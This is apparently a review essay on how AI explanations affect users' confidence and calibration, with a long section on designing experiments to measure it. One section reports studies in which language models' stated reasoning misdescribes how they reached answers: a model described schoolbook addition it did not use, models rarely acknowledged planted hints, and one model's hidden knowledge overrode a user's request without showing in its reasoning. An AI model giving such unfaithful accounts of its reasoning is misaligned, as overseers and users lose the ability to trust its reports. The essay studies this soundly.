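# Overprecision and overconfidence in users of AI explanations: measuring confidence against accuracy in decision tasks

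## What overconfidence means when a person decides with an AI's explanation

Overconfidence is confidence beyond what accuracy justifies. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people quiz questions and comparing how sure people say they are with how often they are right. The same comparison works for people who decide with the help of an AI system. But many of these systems also show an explanation next to the answer, which may make people more confident because it reads well, whether or not it helps them decide correctly.

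*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used questions like this one. A moving cart of 1.5 kg hits a stationary cart of 0.5 kg and sticks to it. Which quantity do the two carts share right after the collision: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? The participant reads the question, then the answer from GPT-3.5 (the language model behind the first ChatGPT), "velocity", with a paragraph about inelastic collisions. She states the probability that the AI's answer is right, then picks her own answer. The AI was right here, but over the pool of 350 questions it was right 55% of the time, and most participants had no specialist knowledge with which to check the paragraph. A participant who says 90% on question after question is therefore overconfident, though no single reply shows it, and 90% was reasonable for the question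 about the carts.

### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three forms of overconfidence in the research. In overestimation, people think they did better than they did, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. In overplacement, people rank themselves too high against others, as when a student guesses that she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. In overprecision, people are too sure that their beliefs are true. Moore and Healy give the example of 100 students who are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five. No more than about ten of them should be wrong, but twenty scored above five. Another common test of overprecision asks people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a true figure, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the true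 figure less than half the time.

These errors can go in opposite directions. On a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On an easy quiz, they tend to underestimate their own scores but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy attribute this to poor information. Someone who expected five points and has only a vague sense of how the quiz went will guess somewhere between five and her real score. If she got three, she may guess four, and if she got nine, she may guess seven. She knows even less about other people, so her guess for them stays closer to five. A group given harder problems will therefore show more overestimation whatever explanation it saw, so a fair comparison of explanations needs equally hard problems in both groups.

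From here on, the main subject is overprecision, but overestimation is also covered where people guess a total score. The two are hard to separate when a person rates her confidence in a single answer. If she is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur, she overrates both her performance on that item and the precision of her knowledge, and her confidence rating can't distinguish between them. Moore and Healy suggest asking about a whole set of items instead. Below, overprecision means excess certainty about a single answer, whether the answer came from the person or the AI, and overestimation means guessing too high a score.

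### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of her answers that are correct. If she is perfectly calibrated, she is right 80% of the time when she says she is 80% confident. Discrimination is how well her confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever its average level.

A person can be well calibrated without being able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two people each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The first says she is 60% confident every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is useless for finding her 40 errors. The second says 95% on every answer that is right and 85% on every answer that is wrong. His lower confidence identifies every error, but his average confidence is 91%, which is 31 points too high. Telling him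 to be less sure could fix his overconfidence, but the same advice wouldn't help her find her errors.

Steyvers and colleagues measured the two separately. They measured discrimination by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants who read the model's ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants never saw, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt that readers could not recover from the explanations.

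People can also be underconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average they guessed too low, by about half a question in the group with plain AI help and nearly one question in the group without AI. Their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75 in those two groups.

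### What the confidence is about

The question "How confident are you?" is incomplete because people who work with an AI can be confident about at least four things, and each must be measured against its own standard.

| Object of confidence | A question that asks for it | What to compare the reply with |
|---|---|---|
| One's own answer | How likely is it that your final answer is correct? | Whether that answer was correct |
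| The AI's answer | How likely is it that the AI's answer is correct? | Whether the AI was correct |
| One's total score | How many of the 20 problems did you get right? | The actual score |
| One's understanding of the AI | How well do you understand how the AI reaches its predictions? | A test of predicting the AI's output |

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT available. After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Their average confidence was only slightly higher for correct answers (82) than for incorrect ones (77). At the end, they estimated that they had solved 16.5 problems on average, but they had solved 13.0. They also estimated that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7, but it averaged 13.65 over 100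 runs. They overrated the AI and themselves by similar amounts, which is consistent with one belief influencing the other but does not establish it.

Confidence in one's understanding is different because people rarely have occasion to test it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked 107 online participants to act as private lenders. The participants saw loan requests in a plain table with an AI's prediction of the risk of default, and rated their understanding of the AI at 4.3 on a seven-point scale. After they explored a version with coloured explanations, the rating rose to 4.8. They then answered eight questions about what the AI would predict for other applicants and got 2.7 right on average, compared with 1.9 expected from guessing. Their rating held up during the test and dropped to 3.6 only when they saw their results. Everyone saw the plain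 table before the coloured one, so extra time with the table may account for part of the rise from 4.3 to 4.8.

The first two rows of the table are often equivalent. When a person adopts the AI's answer, her answer is right exactly when the AI's is, so a consistent person gives the same probability for both. People adopted the AI's answer in 82% of the multiple-choice responses that Steyvers and colleagues collected. In the rest, the two probabilities can differ. Someone who gives the AI's "velocity" a 10% chance and picks "linear momentum" may be up to 90% sure of her own choice. An average of own-answer confidence therefore mixes people who believe the AI with people who are sure it is wrong, so a study has to record whether each person's answer matches the AI's. When people first judge the AI's answer right or wrong and then rate their confidence in that judgment, the study also has to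 record the judgment, because being 90% sure that the answer is wrong means giving it a 10% chance of being right.

### The explanations people see

When an AI predicts from a table of facts or an image, its explanation is often a set of highlights. Chromik and colleagues coloured the table cell for each fact about a loan applicant red if the fact raised the predicted risk of default and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. The risk started at 32%, the share of loans in the data that had defaulted, and having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's risk by 7 points. The figures came from SHAP, a widely used method that takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the input features. Heatmaps highlight parts of a photograph in a similar way. A counterfactual explanation instead names a change, such as a smaller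 loan, that would go with a different outcome. Both kinds of explanation concern a single prediction, but users tend to generalise from them to the AI's overall behaviour, a mistake that *Explanation Navigator* (2026) aims to correct.

Steyvers and colleagues produced written rationales for multiple-choice answers in two steps. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, then prompted the model again to explain that option. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), different systems made the prediction and wrote the reasons. A decision tree predicted, SHAP picked out the three features that contributed most, and a language model turned those into prose.

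Some language models generate a long stretch of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that users of the leading commercial models generally see a summary instead, so they tested raw traces and summaries as separate conditions. Experimenters also edit traces. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used a prompt to turn a long trace from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro into a short first-person text that gave three reasons for the decision, written as if the speaker were working things out in the moment. Participants could easily mistake such a text for a record of the process. Readers of a study of "AI reasoning" should therefore check which of these texts participants saw.

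Palod and colleagues also had a model argue for the answer in one condition, and both for and against it in another. Their comparison group saw only the question and the answer (an "answer-only" condition).

### Why an explanation need not report how the answer arose

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces its reader and faithful if it matches what produced the output. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg. Methods such as SHAP explain a model by changing its inputs and recording its outputs, and the result can oversimplify what the model does. When a language model writes a reason for an earlier answer, it is generating more text, and nothing in that process requires the text to describe the computation behind the answer.

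*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from addition. Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it solved 36 + 59. Part of the process looked like a lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and it ran alongside features that did calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying, and left out the lookup. The paper also reviews experiments that planted the answer in the prompt as a hint. Two models from early 2025 acknowledged the hint about 25% and 39% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava caution that such tests can overstate the problem, but the omissions also occur without planted hints. In one case from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model's background knowledge overrode the user's explicit request, and its visible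 reasoning gave no sign of this.

Even when the reasoning text does affect the answer, a reader may not be able to tell where. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model's reasoning from many points in a solution and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps began by raising the possibility of a mistake. The earlier step made no difference, but the later one, in which the model found a sign error in a point's position, raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%.

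An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Adding digits and carrying is a valid way to check that 36 + 59 is 95, even if the model computed the sum another way, so a reader who follows the steps has good reason to be more confident in this answer. But following them doesn't justify more confidence that she knows how the model adds, or that it will add correctly next time.

### Overconfidence, overreliance and trust

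Overconfidence is a stated belief, while overreliance is the behaviour of following the AI's answer when it is wrong. Trust is an attitude, roughly a willingness to depend on the system, and researchers often measure it with rating scales.

Suppose a person faces four-option questions about which she knows nothing, and the AI gets 40% of them right. She takes the AI's answer each time, because she has nothing better, and states 40% confidence in it. She follows a wrong answer 60% of the time, and each of these counts as overreliance, yet her confidence matches her accuracy and her policy is sensible. A second person takes the same answers but states 90% confidence. Only the second person is overconfident, and researchers who record only final choices cannot tell the two apart. The experiments of Steyvers and colleagues came close to this case. When participants departed from the AI's answer,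 they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the AI was right 39% of the time.

Too much confidence in oneself can reduce reliance on AI. Koch (2026), in the review *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overrated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. Koch also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which higher self-reported trust in AI was correlated with less self-reported critical thinking. The correlation doesn't show whether trust made people careless or whether undemanding work allowed both the trust and the lack of critical thinking.

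Terms vary between papers, so their definitions need checking. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of wrong answers among those a participant judged correct. Each of their participants saw eight answers, four of them wrong. A participant who accepted only one answer, which was wrong, would have false trust of 100% despite accepting just one of the four wrong answers. False trust differs from overreliance as defined above. It is also not an attitude, and the researchers collected ratings of trust and confidence separately.

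### What misplaced confidence costs when accuracy rises

Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues gained from using the AI. They solved 13.0 of 20 problems, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without it. If people get more answers right, it may seem not to matter that they overestimate how many are right.

Overconfidence matters because people use their confidence to decide what to do next. Suppose the 20 answers go into a piece of work where each undetected error costs 12 dollars, and where checking an answer costs 3 dollars and always catches the error. Checking then saves money on average whenever the chance of an error is above 25%. A person who believes that 16.5 of her answers are right puts that chance at 17.5% and skips the checks. The true chance is 35%, so she misses seven errors, which cost her 84 dollars, when checking everything would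 have cost 60. The same participants guessed that they would have solved 11.6 problems without the AI, an error rate of 42%. A person who believed that would check every answer, spend 60 dollars and catch every error. She therefore ends up 24 dollars worse off with the AI, even though her initial answers are better.

These prices are invented, and the result depends on them. If a check costs 3 dollars, the mistaken belief changes the decision only when an error costs between about 9 and 17 dollars. Below that range nobody should check, and above it even the overconfident person does. The same reasoning applies to paying a colleague for a second opinion or betting on an answer. Someone who thinks an answer is 82% likely to be right will accept a bet that risks 4 dollars to win 1. If the true figure is 65%, she loses an average of 75 cents per bet.

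## Why a fluent explanation can raise confidence more than accuracy

A good explanation is evidence that the answer is right, so some rise in confidence is reasonable. When an AI has the right answer, it can usually support it with true facts and valid steps. An argument for a wrong answer must contain a false claim or a gap, which the reader may notice. A researcher therefore needs to know how much confidence should have risen before calling the rise excessive.

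### How much confidence should rise

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the rise. Suppose an AI is right on 60% of questions, and a reader finds its explanation convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right, and 54 of those come with a convincing explanation. The other 40 are wrong, and 32 of those come with a convincing explanation too. The chance that an answer with a convincing explanation is right is therefore

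0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.54 / 0.86 ≈ 63%.

A reader who is 60% confident in the answer should become 63% confident after reading the explanation, so a jump to 85% is 22 points too high. That jump would be justified only if about 24% of wrong answers came with convincing explanations, instead of 80%.

The explanations fail to convince the reader for 14 of the 100 answers. Six of those 14 are right, so her confidence in them should fall to 43%. If she was well calibrated to begin with, explanations should raise her confidence in some answers and lower it in others, leaving her average confidence in the AI at 60%. They can still help her decide. If the questions are yes/no and she rejects the 14 unconvincing answers, she gets 62 right instead of 60, and her average confidence in her own final answers should also rise to 62%.

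When explanations raise people's average confidence in an AI whose accuracy hasn't changed, either people were too unsure before or they are too sure afterwards. The first possibility is one defense of the readers. Another is that people bring expectations from outside the laboratory. Suppose someone uses an assistant at work that is right 95% of the time. If she reports 95% confidence in an experiment where half the answers are wrong, as they were for Palod and colleagues, she will look 45 points overconfident. Her confidence is far too high for these answers, but her reasoning may have been sound, unless the researchers told her how often this AI was right or let her find out.

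The share of wrong answers that convince a reader also depends on how carefully she reads. If she checks each step and catches most of the errors, that share might be 20% instead of 80%. By Bayes' rule, an answer that convinces her then has an 87% chance of being correct, so a jump in confidence to 85% is roughly justified. The same jump is not justified for someone who reads the same explanation without checking it.

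### When people check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if checking it is much easier than doing the task alone. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos describes an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was about as hard as doing the exercise, so people unsurprisingly just accepted the AI's answer.

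Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone got 83.5% right. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the line made no clear difference to overreliance, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes. In 50 by 50 mazes, which are slow to solve alone, the line reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.

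The researchers then varied how hard the AI's suggestions were to check. Another group got written directions ("left, left, up, right") that they had to trace through the maze themselves, and they followed wrong suggestions more often than the group with the highlighted line. For 15 people, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and their overreliance was zero. In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was lower when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, people chose between solving a maze alone for a set sum and taking less money to have the AI's help. They valued an explanation more when the maze was harder, and they valued the highlighted line more than the written directions.

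Readers can check a maze answer by looking carefully at the highlighted line, which crosses a wall if and only if the answer is wrong. Few explanations outside the laboratory can be checked this way. The red and blue cells in a loan table show which facts moved the prediction, but they do this for wrong predictions as well as right ones. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024) reports that explanations based on features reduced overreliance on easy decisions, which looks like the opposite of the maze result. Both results could hold if a list of features helps only readers who already have a fair idea of the answer, whereas anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall.

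Explanations can also save effort without leading to any checking. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. People finished faster with the explanations, but they made no fewer errors from relying too much on the system, and sometimes made more.

The cost-benefit account explains why people accept answers without checking them, but not why they would feel sure of those answers. The participants in the maze experiments had seen the AI get one suggestion in five wrong during practice, so those who skipped the check may still have given the suggested exit only an 80% chance of being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't ask them for probabilities. If people do become too confident, they must be treating something else about the explanation as if it were a check.

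### Ease of reading and coherence

One possible cause is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in what they read. Readers may take this ease as a sign that the content is true and become more confident in it. But language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so the ease is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, suggest that fluent AI text acts as a cue to credibility in this way. They draw on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a 1986 theory of persuasion in which people who don't examine an argument closely rely on surface cues.

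Researchers can test whether ease of reading raises confidence by showing the same explanation in a faint typeface. This is better than making the sentences clumsy, because a careless writer may well be careless about facts too, so readers who trust clumsy prose less could be reasoning correctly. A faint typeface gives no evidence about the AI. If confidence stays the same when the text is harder to read, ease of reading isn't the cause.

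Kahneman and Tversky described a related error in 1973, the illusion of validity. People predict with great confidence when the evidence forms a good story, even if it is thin or out of date. If a personality sketch matches the stereotype of a librarian, they feel sure that the person is a librarian. Kahneman had made the same mistake as a young army psychologist. He and his colleagues watched officer candidates tackle an obstacle course and formed clear views about who would lead well. Months later they compared their forecasts with the commanders' judgments of the candidates and found that the forecasts were barely better than guesses, but they were just as confident about the next group.

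An AI's explanation is likely to be coherent, especially when a model writes it to support an answer it has already chosen. The reader sees several reasons for the same answer and counts their agreement as extra evidence, which is justified only if the reasons are independent. Suppose each of three reasons appears 1.5 times as often with right answers as with wrong ones. If the reasons are independent, together they should raise the reader's confidence in the answer from 60% to 84%. But a large loan, a high monthly payment and a heavy debt burden may be close to one fact in three forms, and one such fact should raise confidence only to 69%.

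If coherence causes the overconfidence, a reason that repeats an earlier one should add about as much confidence as a new reason of the same strength. If people discount the repetition, this explanation fails. The two reasons need to be about the same length, because length alone can affect confidence.

### The feeling of understanding

People also tend to think they understand mechanisms better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step causal account of how it works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's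 explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower than at the start.

Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay understanding of how the world works as coarse and full of gaps, and says most people overrate it.

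Part of the reason may be that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" She wants to know which buttons to press and has no interest in radio waves. A participant who first rates their understanding highly may likewise have been rating how well they can use the device. Some of the later drop in ratings could then come from learning which kind of understanding the researchers meant.

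An AI explanation could raise a reader's confidence in two steps. First, she grasps its conclusion and the sort of facts it mentions, and mistakes this for understanding how the conclusion follows from the facts. Then she becomes surer that the conclusion is right. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments support only part of this account. Their participants overrated their understanding of zippers before anyone had explained zippers to them, so the experiments don't show that reading an explanation causes people to overrate their understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* comes closer, arguing that learners are especially prone to do so when someone explains things to them, as in an online video. The second step needs separate support, because a person can understand an argument and still think its conclusion is false.

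A fluent explanation may raise confidence because it makes readers overestimate how well they understand the AI's reasoning. Researchers could test this by asking readers to write out that reasoning from memory before they state a probability. If the hypothesis is right, readers' ratings of their understanding and their confidence in the answer should both fall. If only the ratings of understanding fall, readers do overestimate their understanding, but that isn't why they trust the answer.

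The kind of test may matter too. In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, taking the test did not lower people's ratings, but seeing their scores did. People guessing an AI's next prediction can always pick an option, so they may not notice what they don't understand, as they would if they tried to describe how a zipper works and had nothing to write.

### The mere presence of an explanation

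People may trust an AI's answer more simply because it comes with an explanation, even if they hardly read it. They may assume that a system able to give reasons must know what it is doing. Lukassen and colleagues connect this idea with a 1978 paper by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz on "mindless" responses to justifications that contain no information. If the presence of an explanation is enough to raise confidence, an explanation that belongs to a different question should raise it as much as the correct one, and so should an explanation that few people bother to work through.

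The written directions in the maze experiments were of that second kind, and the results count against the idea that the mere presence of reasons impresses people. At every level of difficulty, people who saw the directions followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation, so the directions did not appear to increase overreliance. This evidence is limited because the comparison was exploratory and measured people's choices, not their confidence.

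Lukassen and colleagues tested mismatched explanations with language models, not people, as raters. The raters, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had also written the explanations. They judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Each rater received the forecast, the data behind it, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's usual accuracy. It then estimated which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. In some conditions it also received a short narrative that put the SHAP values into prose, written either for that forecast or for a different week.

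| What the language-model rater saw | Correct | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and figures only | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Figures and the matching narrative | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Figures and a narrative for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The paper's abstract attributes the rise in confidence to the presence of text and not its content, but the results are weaker than that claim. The rise with the matching narrative was statistically significant, while the rise with the mismatched one just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051). The effects of the two narratives didn't differ significantly, but this doesn't establish that they were the same. In another experiment with the same task, the narrative raised confidence from 3.81 to 3.92, which could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The accuracy estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

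The clearest result came from forecasts the researchers had spoiled with false data about earlier weeks. The raters flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative but only 15% with one, and their confidence hardly changed. The narratives had described the false figures as if they made sense. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be even more susceptible to fluent text than their raters were. They didn't test any people, so their results can't replace an experiment with human readers, though they are a reason to run one.

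### Handing over the thinking

Someone who solves a problem alone becomes less sure of the result when she hesitates between two options, gets stuck, or takes far longer than she expected. If an AI supplies both the answer and the reasoning, she never runs into these difficulties, so nothing warns her that the question was hard. She may also count the AI's knowledge as her own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people can believe they know something because they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI.

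Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos propose in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each recommendation and explanation, and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. Someone who follows such a rule treats easy and hard questions in much the same way, so they have little reason to be less confident about the hard ones.

This account concerns people's confidence in their own answers more than their confidence in the AI. If it is right, people who work out an answer before they see the AI's should be less overconfident about their final answers than people who delegate the judgment from the start, and their confidence should follow the difficulty of the questions more closely. If both groups are equally overconfident, the missing signs of difficulty aren't the cause. The effect can occur without an AI explanation, because a bare answer already spares people much of the work.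 An explanation would add to the effect only by replacing thinking that people would otherwise have done about the AI's answer.

### Predicting what a model will answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured confidence and accuracy in the same people, with and without explanations. Their 28 volunteers were university students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, and most used language models often. In each trial, a participant saw a yes/no question and the answer from a "robot", which was GPT-4, then guessed how the robot would answer a related question. For example, if the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the second might be about a sports car. Participants saw no explanations in the first phase, but in the second they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

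Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, where random answers would score 50%. With about 700 guesses in each phase, the two-point gain could be due to chance. Accuracy rose most, from 76% to 82%, when the second question spelled out extra background facts. When the second question changed an assumption behind the first, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from random answers.

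Participants' notes on their reasoning help explain the uneven results. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that the model also applied to the second question. Other explanations contained a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer, and some participants switched from a right guess to a wrong one because of it. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

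Hong and Roth found much larger gains when they ran the same test on language models, but the models could decline to guess, and a declined question counted as wrong. In one condition, a model that saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations went from guessing on 67% of questions to 95%. The accuracy of its guesses fell slightly, from 89% to 86%, but its overall score rose from 60% to 82% because it declined fewer questions. The people had to guess every time, so they could not gain in this way.

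The order of the phases makes the rise in confidence hard to interpret. Everyone did the trials without explanations first. By the second phase, they had practised the task and knew more about how the robot tended to answer, and either could have made them more confident. Practice could also account for the small gain in accuracy. The instructions for the second phase told participants to use the explanation and encouraged them to quote from it, which may have suggested that it would help. A second group that did both phases without explanations would have shown how much confidence rises from repetition alone.

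The wording of the confidence question also matters. Hong and Roth asked people how confident they were that they could "reason about" what the robot would answer, rather than how likely their guess was to be right. An explanation gives people more to reason about, so a higher rating may be a reasonable answer even if the guess is no better. A rating of 4.38 out of 5 also doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage. The figures therefore don't show whether participants were overconfident in the second phase or underconfident in the first.

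## Designing a task that isolates the effect of the explanation

Hong and Roth's volunteers all saw the explanations in the second phase, so practice alone may have made them more confident. Ideally, a study compares people who differ only in whether they saw an explanation. No comparison is perfect, and how close a study comes depends on its choice of groups, timing, items, instructions and pay.

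### Comparison groups

Three groups are enough to separate the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. One group works without AI, one sees the AI's answer, and one sees the answer with an explanation. Suppose all three solve the same problems, with these invented results:

| Group | Accuracy | Mean confidence in own answer | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
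| Answer only | 65% | 70% | 5 points |
| Answer with explanation | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

The difference between the bottom two rows is the effect of the explanation, which made people ten points more confident but no more accurate. The top two rows show the effect of the answer alone, because neither group saw an explanation. The answer made people more accurate and halved their overconfidence.

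A study without the answer-only group could compare only the top row with the bottom one. Accuracy rose by 15 points and confidence by 20, so the explained answer would look helpful and only slightly misleading. A designer might credit the explanation with the gain in accuracy, although the answer alone produced all of it. Leaving out the no-AI group is a smaller problem because researchers can still measure the effect of the explanation, but they can't tell whether people would have done better alone. Fernandes and colleagues had no such group in their experiment and relied on scores from an earlier sample.

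The no-AI group has no AI answer to judge, so it can only be used to study people's confidence in their own answers. Even the right comparison does not show which feature of the explanation mattered. An explanation takes time to read, and people may become surer just by spending longer on a problem. A researcher who suspects this can add a group that reads an equally long text restating the question.

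### Showing the help in stages

One person can also go through all three conditions, stating her confidence each time. She answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and may revise hers, then sees the explanation and may revise again. Some people say 90% about nearly everything, and others rarely go above 60%. Comparing each person with herself removes these differences, so a staged study needs fewer people.

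The drawback is that the explanation always comes last. By then she is seeing the problem for the third time, and she may be surer because she has thought about it longer or has already given the same answer twice. Being asked again may also suggest that the new information should change her response. A second group that gets a third look without an explanation would show how much confidence rises for these reasons.

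Stating an answer just before seeing the AI's may also make people less willing to follow the AI. For this reason, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) had participants answer every item alone first, then repeat the whole set in random order with AI help. This leaves more time between the two answers, though participants may remember items from the first round.

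Another option is to give each person explanations on a random half of the items. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show how this can go wrong when people change their behaviour as they get used to the help. They distinguish the immediate effect of AI advice, when someone first gets it, from the habituation effect, which is how much that effect changes after advice on every earlier decision. Their skilling effect is what remains when the advice stops. These effects compare AI advice with no advice, but the same reasoning applies to explanations.

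Suppose each explanation raises a person's confidence by 4 points, plus one point for every explanation she has already seen. If she always gets explanations, the one on the 20th item adds 23 points. In a mixed design, where she gets them on half the items, she has seen only nine or ten before, so it adds about 13 or 14. The mixed design would therefore understate the effect of a product that explains every answer.

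Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always get help, some never do, and others start or stop at different points. It can measure all of these effects, but it needs many people. They simulated users who gradually came to agree with the AI more often. To estimate the overall effect more accurately than the mixed design, their design needed at least 175 people when this drift was strong and about 3,700 when it was weak. For small studies, they suggest two separate groups, one with help throughout and one without. Of the 274 trials of AI-assisted decisions they reviewed, only 51 checked whether the effect changed with exposure or lingered after the help ended.

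### The hard-easy effect and the choice of items

When a task gets harder, people's confidence usually falls less than their accuracy, so they tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. This is known as the hard-easy effect. An extreme case is a user who always gives the AI's answer an 80% chance of being right. She is 20 points overconfident if the AI is right 60% of the time, and 10 points underconfident if it is right 90% of the time. Her behavior is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which items the researcher picked.

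*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect as regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it only partly tracks changes in difficulty, much as the students in Moore and Healy's example guessed scores too close to what they had expected. Language models show the effect too. The researchers asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex who had already reached a given age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They took the true chance from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, while the true chance was 9.6%. On the easier versions, the models tended to be underconfident.

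Studies of AI advice often include far more AI errors than users would normally see, because this reduces the number of participants needed. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a person who sees ten items sees one error, so collecting 300 responses to AI errors takes 300 people. At 60% accuracy, it takes 75. Researchers also pick hard items on purpose. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested veterinary radiologists on the X-rays that earlier experts had disagreed about most.

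One objection is that this design creates overconfidence. The psychologist Peter Juslin argued in 1993 that people are well calibrated on questions drawn at random from their natural environment. On this view, laboratory overconfidence comes largely from experimenters choosing misleading questions. The same objection applies to testing people who have learned to trust a reliable assistant at work.

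The objection holds for claims about how overconfident people are, but not for a difference between groups that saw the same items and the same AI answers. Suppose the answer-only group gives the AI's answers a 70% chance of being right on average, and the group with explanations gives them 80%. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the groups are 10 and 20 points overconfident. If it is right 90% of the time and their confidence stays the same, they are 20 and 10 points underconfident. The explanation adds 10 points of confidence in both cases, and the AI's accuracy cancels out of the comparison because it is the same for both groups.

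But those ten points make calibration worse in the first case and better in the second. A study in which the AI is often wrong can therefore show that explanations raise confidence, but not that they would do harm in ordinary use. The size of the effect may also depend on the items. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers on easy decisions but not on hard ones, so a study with only hard items would have missed the benefit.

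That experiment is also a good example of how to choose items. The researchers started with 30 short biographies for which an AI had guessed the wrong profession, and asked 12 volunteers to classify them without AI. They dropped 11 where the volunteers' most common answer matched the AI's mistake, because a participant who gave that answer might have reached it without the AI's influence. They kept 14 of the rest. Each participant classified nine of these without AI, and the researchers measured an item's difficulty by how much participants disagreed about it. The participant then saw the other five with the AI's wrong guess, mixed with 14 biographies that the AI had classified correctly.

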